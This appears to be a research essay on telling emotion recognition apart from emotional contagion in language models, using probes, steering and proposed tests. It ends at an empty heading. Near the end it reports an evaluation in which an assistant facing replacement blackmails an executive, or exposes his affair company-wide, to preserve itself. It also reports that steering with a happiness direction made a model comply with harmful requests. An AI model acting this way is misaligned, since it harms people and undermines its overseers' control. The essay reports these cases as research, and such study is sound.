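# Separating emotion recognition from emotional contagion inside language models

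## Recognising an emotion, catching it, and reading either from a model

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people often write to them when frightened, angry or bereaved. Two things can then happen inside the model, separately or together. In emotion recognition, the model represents an emotion and attributes it to a particular person, here the user. In emotional contagion, the user's emotion causes the emotion in the model's own output to become more like it. Researchers look for both in the numbers a model computes while it processes text, and they can change those numbers to see how the replies change. This kind of evidence does not settle whether a model feels anything.

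In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 this message: "My dog passed away this morning after fourteen years together." The user adds that they don't know what to do with the dog's things. The model could, for example, give a steady, despairing or oblivious reply. In the steady reply, it would write that fourteen years is a long time to share a home, that this must hurt, and that the bed and the bowl can stay where they are for as long as the user likes. In the despairing reply, it would write that the house will never feel right again and that nothing really helps with a loss like this. In the oblivious reply, it would list charities that accept used pet beds.

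The steady reply is an empathic response, which suits the user's emotion but doesn't require the model to share it. The despairing reply looks like contagion and the oblivious one like a failure of recognition, but the text alone can't establish either. A model might represent the grief well and still answer only the practical question. It might also recognise the grief, stay unaffected by it, and produce gloomy sentences because agreement tends to please people. Telling these cases apart requires examining what happens inside the model before it produces the text.

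### The distinction in people

*New Perspectives on Emotional Contagion* (Hatfield, Bensman and colleagues, 2014) restates a 1994 definition of contagion in which people automatically mimic the faces, voices, postures and movements of others, and their emotions converge as a result. The copied expression feeds back into how the person feels, producing a weaker version of the other's emotion. Hatfield and colleagues describe the process as unintentional, uncontrollable and largely outside awareness. A language model has no face to copy with, so this mechanism does not carry over to it, but the convergence can.

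De Vignemont and Singer (2006), in *The empathic brain*, set four conditions for empathy: a person must be in an affective state, it must match another person's, it must be caused by observing or imagining the other's state, and the person must know that the other is its source. Someone who works out that a friend is anxious, without feeling anxious, is not in the required state. De Vignemont and Singer call this cognitive perspective-taking, and it is the nearest human counterpart to emotion recognition in a model. Feeling sorry for a jealous friend is sympathy, because the two people's states do not match. A baby who cries because other babies are crying shows contagion, because it shares their state but need not know where that state came from.

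On this account, empathy differs from contagion only in that the person knows whose emotion it is. *Distinct effects of empathy on self–other processing* describes a theory by the psychologists Bird and Viding in which contagion produces the shared feeling and "self–other tagging" then marks it as someone else's.

Personal distress follows when the boundary blurs. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, describes it as an empathic reaction so intense that the other's suffering becomes one's own burden, and people in this state often want to withdraw. Their distress need not match the other person's emotion, as the definition in *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* specifies. A friend who hears about the dog and panics is distressed but hasn't caught grief. Similarly, when a chatbot gives an agitated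 reply to a sad message, its tone has changed, but not necessarily toward what the user feels.

Recognising an emotion and sharing it are separable in people. Singer reports no significant correlation between how well individuals infer others' mental states and how strongly they empathise, and describes psychopathy as a condition in which people can still infer others' mental states but share their feelings less. Hatfield and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which participants' judgements of another person's feelings depended heavily on what that person claimed to feel, while the participants' own emotions responded more to non-verbal cues.

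When two people are both sad, an observer can't tell whether one caught the sadness from the other, so experimenters trying to detect this influence have to give them different emotions. Hartmann, Lengersdorff and colleagues (2022), in *Emotional Ego- and Altercentric Biases in High-Functioning Autism Spectrum Disorder*, did this with a virtual ball game. The game could include the participant and exclude the other player, or the reverse, and participants then rated either their own feelings or the other player's. When one player was included and the other excluded, participants' ratings of their own feelings shifted toward the other player's state, and their ratings of the other player's feelings shifted toward their own. Participants who only watched a game between other people showed almost no such shift.

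### A precedent in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have long argued over the same question of method in research on pain. Scans had shown that being hurt and watching someone else get hurt activate some of the same brain regions, and many researchers took this as evidence that observers share the pain. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, looked at finer patterns across the whole brain. They applied painful heat to volunteers' forearms and feet, then showed the volunteers pictures of injured hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries as their own. One pattern tracked the intensity of felt pain and a different one tracked the intensity of observed pain. Each could separate high from low intensity with 100% accuracy in people whose scans had not been used to build it, but was at chance on the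 other kind of pain, so the overlap in active regions did not mean that felt and observed pain shared a representation.

The argument continued when Li, Racey and colleagues (2024), in *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, applied the felt-pain pattern to three other sets of scans. In two sets, the pattern responded more strongly to pictures of pain than to matched pictures without pain, most clearly among people who report feeling pain when they see it. The third set did not show this difference. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* had earlier identified a pattern common to observed injuries and pained faces, and Li and colleagues note that this pattern could also distinguish levels of heat pain. The results may conflict partly because Krishnan and colleagues used only painful pictures and ranked them by intensity, while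 Li and colleagues compared painful pictures with painless ones. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* also notes a concern that the shared responses reflect arousal or unpleasantness in general.

Similar brain activity is only correlational evidence. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) tried an intervention in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*. Their volunteers took naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, in one session and a placebo in another. In both sessions they received electric shocks and watched a confederate of the experimenters who appeared to receive them too. On naltrexone, the 35 volunteers with usable data rated their own pain lower and found the other person's pain less unpleasant to watch, but their estimates of how much the other person was hurting did not change significantly.

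This is roughly what we would expect if felt and shared pain depend on a common mechanism and recognition does not. But the evidence is weak. The team had predicted that naltrexone would increase pain, a technical fault left them without usable scans, and the drug's effect on participants' ratings of their own pain did not differ significantly from its effect on their ratings of the other person's pain.

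### Why a text predictor represents emotions

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's vocabulary, "desperate" is a token and so is the fragment "desper". The model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer updates a long list of numbers attached to that token, called activations. At an early layer, the activations for "away" in the dog message may reflect little more than the word itself. Later layers bring in information from earlier tokens, including "dog" and "passed", so the activations can reflect a death rather than a holiday. At the end of the stack, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

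In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of fiction, news, forum posts and conversations. Given the words "She carried the empty lead home and began to", a good predictor gives "cry" a much higher probability than "whistle". It can do this more reliably if its activations represent her state of mind. Sofroniew and colleagues make this argument by pointing out that a frustrated customer phrases a response differently from a satisfied one, and that a desperate character makes choices that a calm one would not.

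The argument applies to everyone in a text, not just to whoever has the strongest feelings. Suppose a pet owner weeps in a vet's surgery while the vet stays composed. The next line of dialogue depends on who is speaking, and a predictor that represented only one mood for the whole scene would predict the vet's lines badly. So there is good reason to expect a model to represent several people's emotions and to link each emotion to the person who feels it. Experiments are needed to find out how models do this, and how well.

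In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant. For example, they might have people compare two replies to the dog message, then adjust the model to favour the kind those people preferred. The chat is still one continuous text, with a label marking the start of each turn. In the format that Sofroniew and colleagues use, the label for the assistant's turn ends in a colon. Activations at this assistant colon come after the user's whole message and before the first word of the reply, so they are a natural place to look for whatever will shape the reply's tone.

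The model continues this text much as it would continue a story. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore treat the assistant as a character that the model writes, "almost like an author writing about someone in a novel". Post-training determines much of this character's behaviour, but developers cannot specify what it should do in every situation, and the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining. People in books and on forums comfort one another but also make one another feel worse, so pretraining gives the model examples to draw on for both steady and despairing replies. Because the assistant is also a character, it is useful for the model to represent its emotional state as well as the user's.

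### Directions, probes and steering

A single token can have thousands of activations at each layer, far too many to interpret one by one. Researchers look instead for a direction, or vector: a pattern across the activations that stands for a concept. One way to find a direction for sadness is to run the model on many stories about sad characters and many about characters with other emotions, and subtract one average from the other:

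*v* = (average activations on sad stories) − (average activations across all the emotions)

Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors in essentially this way, with some extra cleaning. For example, if a model had only three activations per token, and the sad stories averaged (4, 1, 2) while the whole collection averaged (1, 1, 3), the sadness direction would be (3, 0, −1).

A probe reads a property off the activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. If the toy model's activations at the assistant colon are (2, 5, 1) after the dog message, the sadness score is 3×2 + 0×5 − 1×1 = 5. If they are (0, 5, 2) after a question about tax forms, the score is −2. Li and colleagues calculated the same kind of weighted sum on brain scans, with one weight for each small volume of brain. Other probes are small classifiers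 that learn from labelled examples, such as messages from calm and distressed users.

A high score means that the activations carry the information. It does not show whether the model uses that information, or whether the pattern represents the emotion or just words that tend to appear near it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) supports the second doubt. It found that averaged static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context, reproduce much of what emotion probes decode. Krishnan and colleagues proposed three requirements for a brain pattern that represents pain, and these are a sensible standard for emotion probes too. The pattern should track the intensity of pain, not respond to experiences that are not painful, and work across different kinds of pain. A sadness probe would fall short if it also responded to anger, or if it worked for the death of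 a pet but not for a divorce.

Steering is the counterpart of the naltrexone experiment. Researchers add a direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtract it, and watch the output:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original list of activations, *v* is the direction and *α* is the strength. Adding the toy sadness direction at half strength to (2, 5, 1) gives (3.5, 5, 0.5). If a reply about tax forms becomes mournful when this direction is added, but not when an unrelated direction of the same size is added, then the sadness direction can influence tone.

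Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to shift Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated preferences. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Defrauding elderly people scored 583, and being trusted with something important scored 2,465. Adding a "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding a "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

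Steering also has limits. It shows what a direction can do when someone intervenes on it, which may differ from what it does in an ordinary conversation, and it does not reveal whose emotion the direction represents. Sofroniew and colleagues found that messages about loss, like the one about the dog, raise the "sad" reading at the assistant colon. That reading could come from a model that had registered the user's grief or from one that was about to write a grieving reply.

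## What would show recognition, and what would show contagion

A rise in the "sad" reading after the dog message fits both recognition and contagion, so we need definitions that let an experiment find one without the other. For recognition, the activations must link the emotion to the user, not to the assistant or to someone the user mentions. For contagion, the reply must express more of the user's emotion than a reply to the same request from a user in a neutral mood.

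Take a user who is furious about a cancelled train and wants help claiming a refund. All four combinations are possible:

| | Reply does not move toward anger | Reply moves toward anger |
|---|---|---|
| **Model represents the user's anger** | Acknowledges that the delay was infuriating, then explains the claim form | Joins in and calls the rail company a disgrace |
| **Model does not represent it** | Lists the same steps it would give anyone | Lists the steps in a curt, irritable tone |

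A model that replies irritably to an angry message without recognizing the anger resembles a baby who cries because other babies are crying. A text predictor could easily do this, since hostile sentences often follow hostile sentences in its training data, regardless of who wrote them. When a model both represents the anger and replies angrily, the representation may have caused the reply or only accompanied it.

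### Look-alikes

Sofroniew and colleagues found that when a user tells Claude that everything is terrible, the "loving" direction becomes active before and during the reply. The user's emotion makes the reply more emotional but not more miserable, as one would expect of an empathic response. Researchers using a crude measure of tone could mistake this for contagion, because a gentle condolence and a despairing one might both score as sombre. They therefore need to compare specific emotions.

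A model may also react to the situation itself. In another prompt from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user feels great after taking Tylenol for pain and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams increased the "terrified" reading in Claude's later layers, even on the user's cheerful words. The user isn't terrified, and the reply doesn't have to sound terrified. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the reading as the model's assessment of the situation. Psychologists call this appraisal, and Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, describe it as the process that determines which emotion, if any, a situation produces.

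If the same user had been frightened, the "terrified" reading would have matched their fear, and a researcher could have mistaken it for recognition or contagion even though the dose alone explained it. An experiment therefore has to vary the facts of a situation separately from the user's feelings about it.

### Why ordinary conversations cannot decide

Users and chatbots usually share a tone. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) compared users' messages with the chatbot replies that immediately followed. For every emotion it measured, each extra unit in the user's message went with between 0.089 and 0.333 more units in the reply.

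Suppose 90% of sad users receive sombre replies and 90% of other users do not. A probe that detects only the tone of the coming reply will then identify sad users with 90% accuracy, which will look like good evidence of recognition. Collecting more conversations of the same kind won't expose the error. The shared tone doesn't establish contagion either, since a funeral can make both the message and the reply sombre.

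The remedy is to pair every user emotion with every assistant emotion equally often, as Sofroniew and colleagues did by scripting dialogues between, for example, an excited human and a melancholy assistant. The user's emotion then gives no information about the assistant's, so a probe that tracks the wrong speaker's emotion scores at chance. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports a clean separation for other concepts. Its probes in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, were almost perfect on the concept they were trained on and at chance on the others.

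Researchers can use scripted dialogues to study how a model represents two people's emotions, but not what the model would have replied, because someone else wrote the assistant's lines. To measure contagion, they have to vary the user's emotion and let the model write its own replies.

### The attribution test

In the attribution test, a researcher holds the assistant's emotion fixed and checks whether a probe can still name the user's. With *K* possible assistant emotions, the score is:

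*R* = (1/*K*) Σₐ *P*(probe names the user's emotion | assistant's emotion is *a*) − *b*

Here *b* is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the words of the conversation. Using chance for *b* would overstate how much the activations add. In *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026), a probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct picked the right emotion out of ten with 63.6% accuracy. Chance was 10%, but a classifier based on weighted word counts reached 54.6%, so the activations added nine percentage points. The texts were also short descriptions of one person's situation, with no second speaker, so the result shows that the model represents an emotion but not that it assigns the emotion to anyone.

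Testing attribution requires a further check that keeps the emotions the same but changes who feels them. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people felt different emotions. When a later sentence mentioned one of them again, the reading for that person's emotion rose in the later layers, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. The same method can distinguish "I'm calm but my sister is terrified" from the reverse when the user is one of the two people.

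Where in the text researchers take the reading also matters. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a pain direction in 25 models by subtracting average activations on control sentences, such as ones about fear or anger, from those on sentences about pain. They then took readings along this direction at the end of 420 short conversations. On a standardised scale, conversations in which the user insulted or mistreated the model averaged +0.43, ordinary ones −0.35, and ones in which the user was suffering −0.60. Readings along the fear and negative-emotion directions were higher when the user was suffering than when the user insulted or mistreated the model.

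Tagliabue and colleagues point out that this pain direction, which appears specific to the model itself, could instead represent the pain of whoever is about to speak. They cannot distinguish the two because they read the activations just before the model's reply, when the model is the next speaker. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to read the activations during different speakers' turns, including those of speakers other than the assistant.

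### The transfer test

For the transfer test, the model answers the same requests from users in different moods, and a classifier or human judge labels the emotion in each reply. The results go into a matrix with one row for each user emotion *i* and one column for each reply emotion *j*:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(reply shows *j* | user feels *i*) − *P*(reply shows *j* | user is neutral)

The diagonal entries, where *i* and *j* are the same emotion, measure copying. Their average across the user emotions is a simple contagion score. The other entries measure response, such as an increase in calm replies to angry users. Each row adds up to zero because an increase in one kind of reply means an equal decrease among the others.

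Without the neutral baseline, a model's usual tone can look like an emotion copied from the user. Bollepally and colleagues had Llama write one or two sentences in reply to 20 messages for each emotion, then checked which of ten emotion directions each reply matched best. The best match was the user's own emotion for 85% of grateful messages and 75% of hopeful ones, but for only 10% of furious messages and none of the devastated ones. Pleasant emotions may spread to the model more readily than unpleasant ones, or the model might sound grateful and hopeful to everyone because it was instructed to act as a medical assistant. Replies to neutral messages could have ruled out the second explanation, but the study had none.

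A baseline can also change which emotions seem contagious. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts and comments. Leaving out neutral text, they found that comments matched the emotion of the post 25.5% of the time, averaged over six emotions. Fear had the highest rate, at 47.8%, but it made up 43.0% of all non-neutral comments, so fearful posts drew only slightly more fear than usual. Anger, disgust and sadness matched in 15.7%, 12.1% and 11.0% of cases, well above their usual shares, which together came to 16.2% of non-neutral content. Measured against these overall shares, which are a rough substitute for a neutral baseline, fear looks less contagious than the other three emotions.

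Dube and colleagues trace much of the fear to the agents' standing instructions, which tell them, for instance, that they wake up fresh each session. A typical post took up less than 1% of the text an agent received before commenting. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) also found only a weak association between the tone of posts or comments on Moltbook and the tone of their replies. Of the replies to negative posts or comments, 53% were neutral and 30% were negative.

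*ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (Bardol, 2025) describes an early attempt at such a matrix, in which GPT-4 answered 52 questions worded positively, neutrally and negatively. According to the paper's table, negative and neutral wording both produced 11.5% negative answers, while positive wording raised positive answers from 15.4% to 50%. The evidence is poor, however, because the text and the table give different counts of negative answers, and because GPT-4 rated whether its own answers agreed with the question rather than their emotional tone.

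### The causal test

Copying can happen with or without the help of recognition. To find out which, a researcher blocks the model's representation of the user's emotion and watches the reply. If *u* is the direction for that emotion, subtracting the part of the activations *h* that lies along it removes the information the direction carries:

*h*′ = *h* − ((*h*·*u*) / (*u*·*u*)) *u*

The dot stands for the weighted sum that a probe calculates. In the earlier toy example, the activations *h* are (2, 5, 1) and the sadness direction *u* is (3, 0, −1), so *h*·*u* is 5 and *u*·*u* is 10. Subtracting 5/10, or half, of *u* from *h* leaves (0.5, 5, 1.5), which scores zero on the sadness direction.

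If the model copies the user's sad tone less when the researcher blocks its representation of the user's sadness, some of the contagion passes through recognition. If the copying persists, the model may be copying tone directly from the words. The researcher should also measure warmth toward sad users, since blocking recognition could remove the empathic response and leave the contagion unchanged. As a control, the researcher should remove a random direction that disrupts the model's output about as much.

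A researcher can also run the experiment in the other direction, by adding sadness to the assistant's own tone and checking whether the model starts to judge neutral users as sad. This would parallel the ball game in which people's own feelings shifted their ratings of another player's feelings.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a model receives the same request to reschedule an appointment 100 times from users in each of four moods. The counts of its replies by emotion are invented:

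| User's mood | Sad reply | Angry reply | Joyful reply | Calm reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 0 | 20 | 75 |
| Sad | 25 | 0 | 5 | 70 |
| Angry | 15 | 2 | 3 | 80 |
| Joyful | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

Subtracting the neutral row from the others gives the transfer matrix, in percentage points:

| User's mood | Sad reply | Angry reply | Joyful reply | Calm reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | **+20** | 0 | −15 | −5 |
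| Angry | +10 | **+2** | −17 | +5 |
| Joyful | −5 | 0 | **+40** | −35 |

The model copies joy strongly, sadness moderately and anger hardly at all, for an average of about 21 points. It responds to angry users with more calm but also more sadness, which is less helpful.

In scripted dialogues where the assistant's emotion is fixed, a probe identifies the user's emotion 80% of the time and a word-based classifier does so 60% of the time, so *R* is 20 points. The researcher then blocks the direction for the user's sadness. Sad replies to sad users drop from 25 to 10, while sad replies to neutral users stay at 5. Copying, the difference between the two, falls from 20 points to 5, which means about three quarters of it depended on the representation of the user's sadness. Blocking a random direction instead leaves sad replies to sad users at 24, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the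 drop.

### Hard cases

**Shared joy.** A user announces that their daughter has just taken her first steps, and the reply is delighted. Empathy, contagion and the model's own appraisal of the news would all produce this delight. To separate them, a researcher can keep the news the same and change how the user feels about it. If a user who is anxious about the stairs still gets a delighted reply, the news probably explains the delight. If the delight appears only when the user is delighted, contagion becomes more plausible. But an empathic reply would also show less delight to an anxious user, so the researcher also needs the causal test.

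When a user calmly pastes in a furious email from their landlord and asks for help answering it, a model that recognises the emotions correctly will attribute the anger to the landlord. If its draft turns hostile, the anger has spread from the email, not from the user, who is calm. A probe for anger alone would not distinguish recognition from contagion here. Sofroniew and colleagues saw Claude's "desperate" reading rise simply because the model was processing an executive's desperate emails.

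A user may hide distress, for example by writing "All fine here, just need to know how to register a death." A model that recognized the emotion would represent grief even though the user claims to be fine. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe on dialogues that included characters concealing or not expressing their emotions, and it identified the hidden emotion from 15 options with 76% accuracy, compared with 6.7% by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little discernible emotional content, so it may have learned quirks of the training dialogues. Testing for contagion here requires labeling both the emotion the user has and the one they display, because a brisk reply would copy the displayed emotion while a mournful one would move toward the grief.

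When a user asks the model to role-play a grieving widower, the sadness in the reply belongs to the requested character, so it is not evidence of contagion. A test for contagion should compare the model's replies to the same request from a sad user and from a user in a neutral mood. If the widower is sadder for the sad user, the difference counts as contagion.

### Why asking the model is a weak test

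It would be much easier to ask a model whether it has caught the user's sadness. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested how well models report emotional states by first inducing them. Ferrara added the pain direction from Tagliabue and colleagues, or a direction for sadness or fear, to a model's activations while it completed 120 neutral tasks. In a new turn, Ferrara asked the model whether anything had changed and had it choose among pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing.

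The experiment used three wordings of the question and four strengths of steering. It included trials with no injection and trials with random directions that disrupted the output as much as the pain direction did. Another control gave the model the text it had written under steering, but without the injected state, to test whether it could infer the answer from its own gloomy sentences.

Ferrara ran the main test on Llama-3.1-8B and on two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one of which had extra training to stop it denying that it has feelings. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and strength, the models never named the injected pain. In the other combination, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of the same 120 when it had only its text to go on. The models did no better with sadness and fear. In 106 of the 108 conditions across all three emotions, the injected state never led to a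 correct answer that the text alone had not produced. The larger Qwen2.5-32B named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials.

The information was nonetheless available. A probe at the last token before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when only the altered text was present. After training on 80 tasks, the smaller models reported the injected emotion correctly on all 40 new ones. The pain direction also affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials under the pain direction and in at most 29% under the sadness direction.

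Ferrara also kept the directions active while the models answered. At about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used, the models still named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At the highest strength, Qwen2.5-7B named fear in 37.2% of its reports about itself, but in only 7.5% of its judgements of a neutral passage presented as someone else's. This suggests that part of the steering's effect was specific to its reports about itself. Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself and 38.3% of its judgements of the neutral passage, so the steering had changed how it judged emotion in general.

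These were injected states in fairly small models, and Ferrara cites earlier work in which production models sometimes detected and named injected concepts. A state that a model catches from a user might also be easier to report. Still, a model's denial is weak evidence that it has caught nothing. A model's claim to feel an emotion is also weak evidence, since Qwen2.5-7B said it felt calm in 41% of trials with nothing injected.

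### Whether the emotion would be the model's own

Even if all three tests pointed to contagion, Goldenberg and Gross would hesitate to call the result an emotion. They argue that emotions have two functions, interpreting situations and reorganising how a creature processes them. A frightened person's attention narrows and their decisions speed up for as long as the fear lasts. In their view, Claude's emotion directions partly perform the first function but not the second, because the directions alter the output as any other feature of the context would. They also note that the same human emotion produces variable patterns of brain activity, so a consistent direction for fear looks to them more like a learned concept of fear than like fear itself.

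Goldenberg and Gross would accept evidence of sustained changes in attention, processing speed, and the type and likelihood of responses. Bollepally and colleagues found that while Llama wrote its reply, emotion-related words in the user's message received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the user's other words. This falls well short of what Goldenberg and Gross want because it doesn't show that an emotional state redirected attention. Emotional words may attract attention because they carry much of the message's meaning. Goldenberg and Gross also claim that attention in these models does not narrow. But attention does depend on the input, so experimenters could test this claim by steering fear and measuring the change in attention.

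Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, objects that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character or the user, so the representation alone does not make the model afraid. Zare argues that steering doesn't show that the model has the emotion either, because changing a concept that helps predict text will naturally affect the text. In Zare's view, an emotion belongs to a system only if something is at stake for that system. A low battery limits what a robot can do whether or not anything mentions it, whereas a model can ignore or contradict a sentence saying that its power is low. Zare adds that lasting emotional character would also require a continuous history and a stable model of itself.

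*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) similarly suggests that the directions may work more like beliefs about people's emotions, including the assistant character's, than like emotions. But it does not treat the overlap between self and other as decisive, since human brains probably use some of the same mechanisms for both.

The functional reply is that an emotion can be a state defined by its causes and effects, whether or not anyone feels it. Adolphs and Andler defend this approach for emotions in general in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person and depend on internal emotion concepts. They accept that the model uses these concepts to simulate characters, but the assistant is the character that carries out users' tasks, so a desperate assistant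 behaves differently from a calm one. They also question whether an emotion must persist, because a transformer can reconstruct it from earlier text whenever it is needed.

This reply is a better argument for studying the states than for calling them the model's own. Zare already accepts that emotion concepts have causal effects, and those effects do not give the system anything to lose. The definition of contagion does not depend on whose states they are. If a user's despair makes a model's advice more despairing, the advice is worse whether the despair belongs to the model, the assistant character or nobody.

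## Emotion directions that do not say whose emotion it is

Researchers need a direction for an emotion before they can test for recognition or contagion. They usually build it from texts in which one person feels one emotion, so they can't tell from the direction alone whether the model links the emotion to the user, the assistant or someone else.

### Film reviews and scenarios about "you"

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a single direction from negative to positive sentiment. They gave small GPT-2 and Pythia models templated film reviews, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", and compared the activations on positive and negative words. Thirty adjectives of each kind were enough to find a direction that also separated positive from negative words in ordinary web text. When the team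 removed such a direction from every token of real reviews that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The reviews can't separate the writer's opinion from the tone of the next word, because the model continues each review in the reviewer's voice. The word "terrible" is both a correct judgement of what the reviewer felt and a continuation in the same mood.

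Tigges and colleagues also used stories about two people. In one, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The model has to predict whether John feels excited or nervous. A positive-to-negative direction can't answer this alone, because the story contains one attitude of each kind. Pythia-2.8B relied partly on position. Its attention heads, which move information between tokens, moved it mainly from the comma after John's clause to the next mention of his name. Swapping the information at the commas weakened the model's preference for the right answer by 37%, about as much as swapping the words of the clauses (38%). With 22 unrelated tokens after each clause, the full stops mattered 15% more than the clauses.

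Even a small model can assign a feeling to the right person. It does this by storing the feeling near that person's name and retrieving it later, a process that researchers miss if they read only the emotion direction.

Other researchers in 2023 studied separate emotions in Llama-2-Chat-13B. They used GPT-4 to write more than 1,200 short scenarios that would provoke happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust without naming the emotion. The scenarios were written in the second person, in the style of "You live alone, and you hear the back door open." Activations in later layers formed a distinct cluster for each emotion, and the researchers treated the resulting directions as measures of the model's own emotional arousal. The unmodified model refused all 500 requests in a harmful set. It complied with all of them when the researchers added the happiness direction, but still refused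 them all when they added the sadness direction.

In a prompt about an intruder, "you" could refer to the model, a reader or the hero of a story, and the intruder would frighten any of them, so the word does not show that the fear is the model's own. To find out whose fear the direction represents, a researcher would need to test the same events told about "her", and a version in which "you" stay calm while a neighbour panics. The compliance result is also ambiguous. The happiness direction may have put the assistant in a good mood, or it may have made agreement a more likely continuation because cheerful text contains a lot of agreement.

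### From 205,200 stories to 171 vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues built a much larger set of directions for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their prompts and word lists appear in full in the appendix to Hollowell (2026), *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. The method has five steps:

1. The team listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence.
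2. For each pairing of word and topic, Claude wrote 12 stories of about a paragraph, or 205,200 in total. The prompt asked for a mix of first and third person. It banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the emotion had to come through in actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting.
3. The team ran the model on each story and averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
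4. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all 171 emotions.
5. They ran the model on emotionally neutral conversations, found the main patterns in how those activations varied, and removed from every vector enough of these patterns to account for half of the variance.

If *v* is an emotion's vector after the fourth step, and each *p*ⱼ is a neutral pattern scaled to length one, the fifth step gives:

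*v*′ = *v* − Σⱼ (*v*·*p*ⱼ) *p*ⱼ

Suppose neutral text varies mainly in the third activation of the toy model, so that *p* is (0, 0, 1). The sadness direction (3, 0, −1) then becomes (3, 0, 0).

Every topic appears equally often with every emotion, so subtracting the average cancels out the effect of topic. Removing the neutral patterns takes out other variation unrelated to emotion. But no step separates one person's emotion from another's. The character is "I" in some stories and "she" in others, and the averaging merges them. Each story also follows one character with one emotion, so the character's emotion almost always matches the tone of the next sentence.

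The team then checked whether the vectors formed a sensible map of emotions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next such line at right angles to it. The first line ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings, position on this line correlated with valence, or how pleasant people judged each emotion to be, at *r* = 0.81. The second line separated angry or playful states from serene or reflective ones, and correlated with ratings of arousal, or how activated a person is, at *r* = 0.66.

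Sofroniew and colleagues call these findings unsurprising and treat them as a sanity check, because they would expect a simple model of word meanings to produce similar results. The map also doesn't show who has the emotion, because fear lies close to panic and far from joy whether the frightened person is the user, the assistant or a character in a novel.

### The same vectors for every character

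The emotion vectors respond to whichever emotion matters for the words that come next, regardless of who has it. In one transcript, an overexcited user greets Claude and Claude replies warmly. The "happy" vector is high on both speakers' words, while the "calm" vector is high only on Claude's. The "desperate" vector responds to an executive's pleading emails, and also when Claude writes during a coding task that it has used 501,000 tokens and still has work to do.

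These readings depend on more than the emotion word itself. When a user writes that they are not feeling an emotion, the early layers respond much as if they were feeling it, but the reading drops almost to zero by the late layers.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no convincing evidence of a direction that stays active for as long as a particular character has an emotion. The model may instead attend to earlier tokens, much as Pythia did with the commas. They also found that vectors built from dialogues between a human and an assistant were very similar to vectors built from the same dialogues with the speakers renamed "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model represents the current speaker's emotion differently from the other speaker's, but neither representation is specific to the assistant.

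Their term "functional emotions" fits this picture because it refers to emotional expression and behaviour driven by emotion concepts, not to a lasting mood. Their evidence includes a test in which an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced by another system. The assistant learns that the executive in charge is having an affair, and in 22% of runs it blackmails him. Across several versions of this test, adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it much rarer. When the team strongly subtracted the "calm" vector, the model often told the whole company about the affair instead.

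The vectors clearly affect what the assistant does. But nothing in the desperation vector refers to the assistant. The researchers attribute the desperation to the assistant because they measured its actions. They also steered throughout the evaluation. If they steered on the tokens of the executive's emails, he may have seemed more desperate too, and so an easier target.

### Meaning or telltale words

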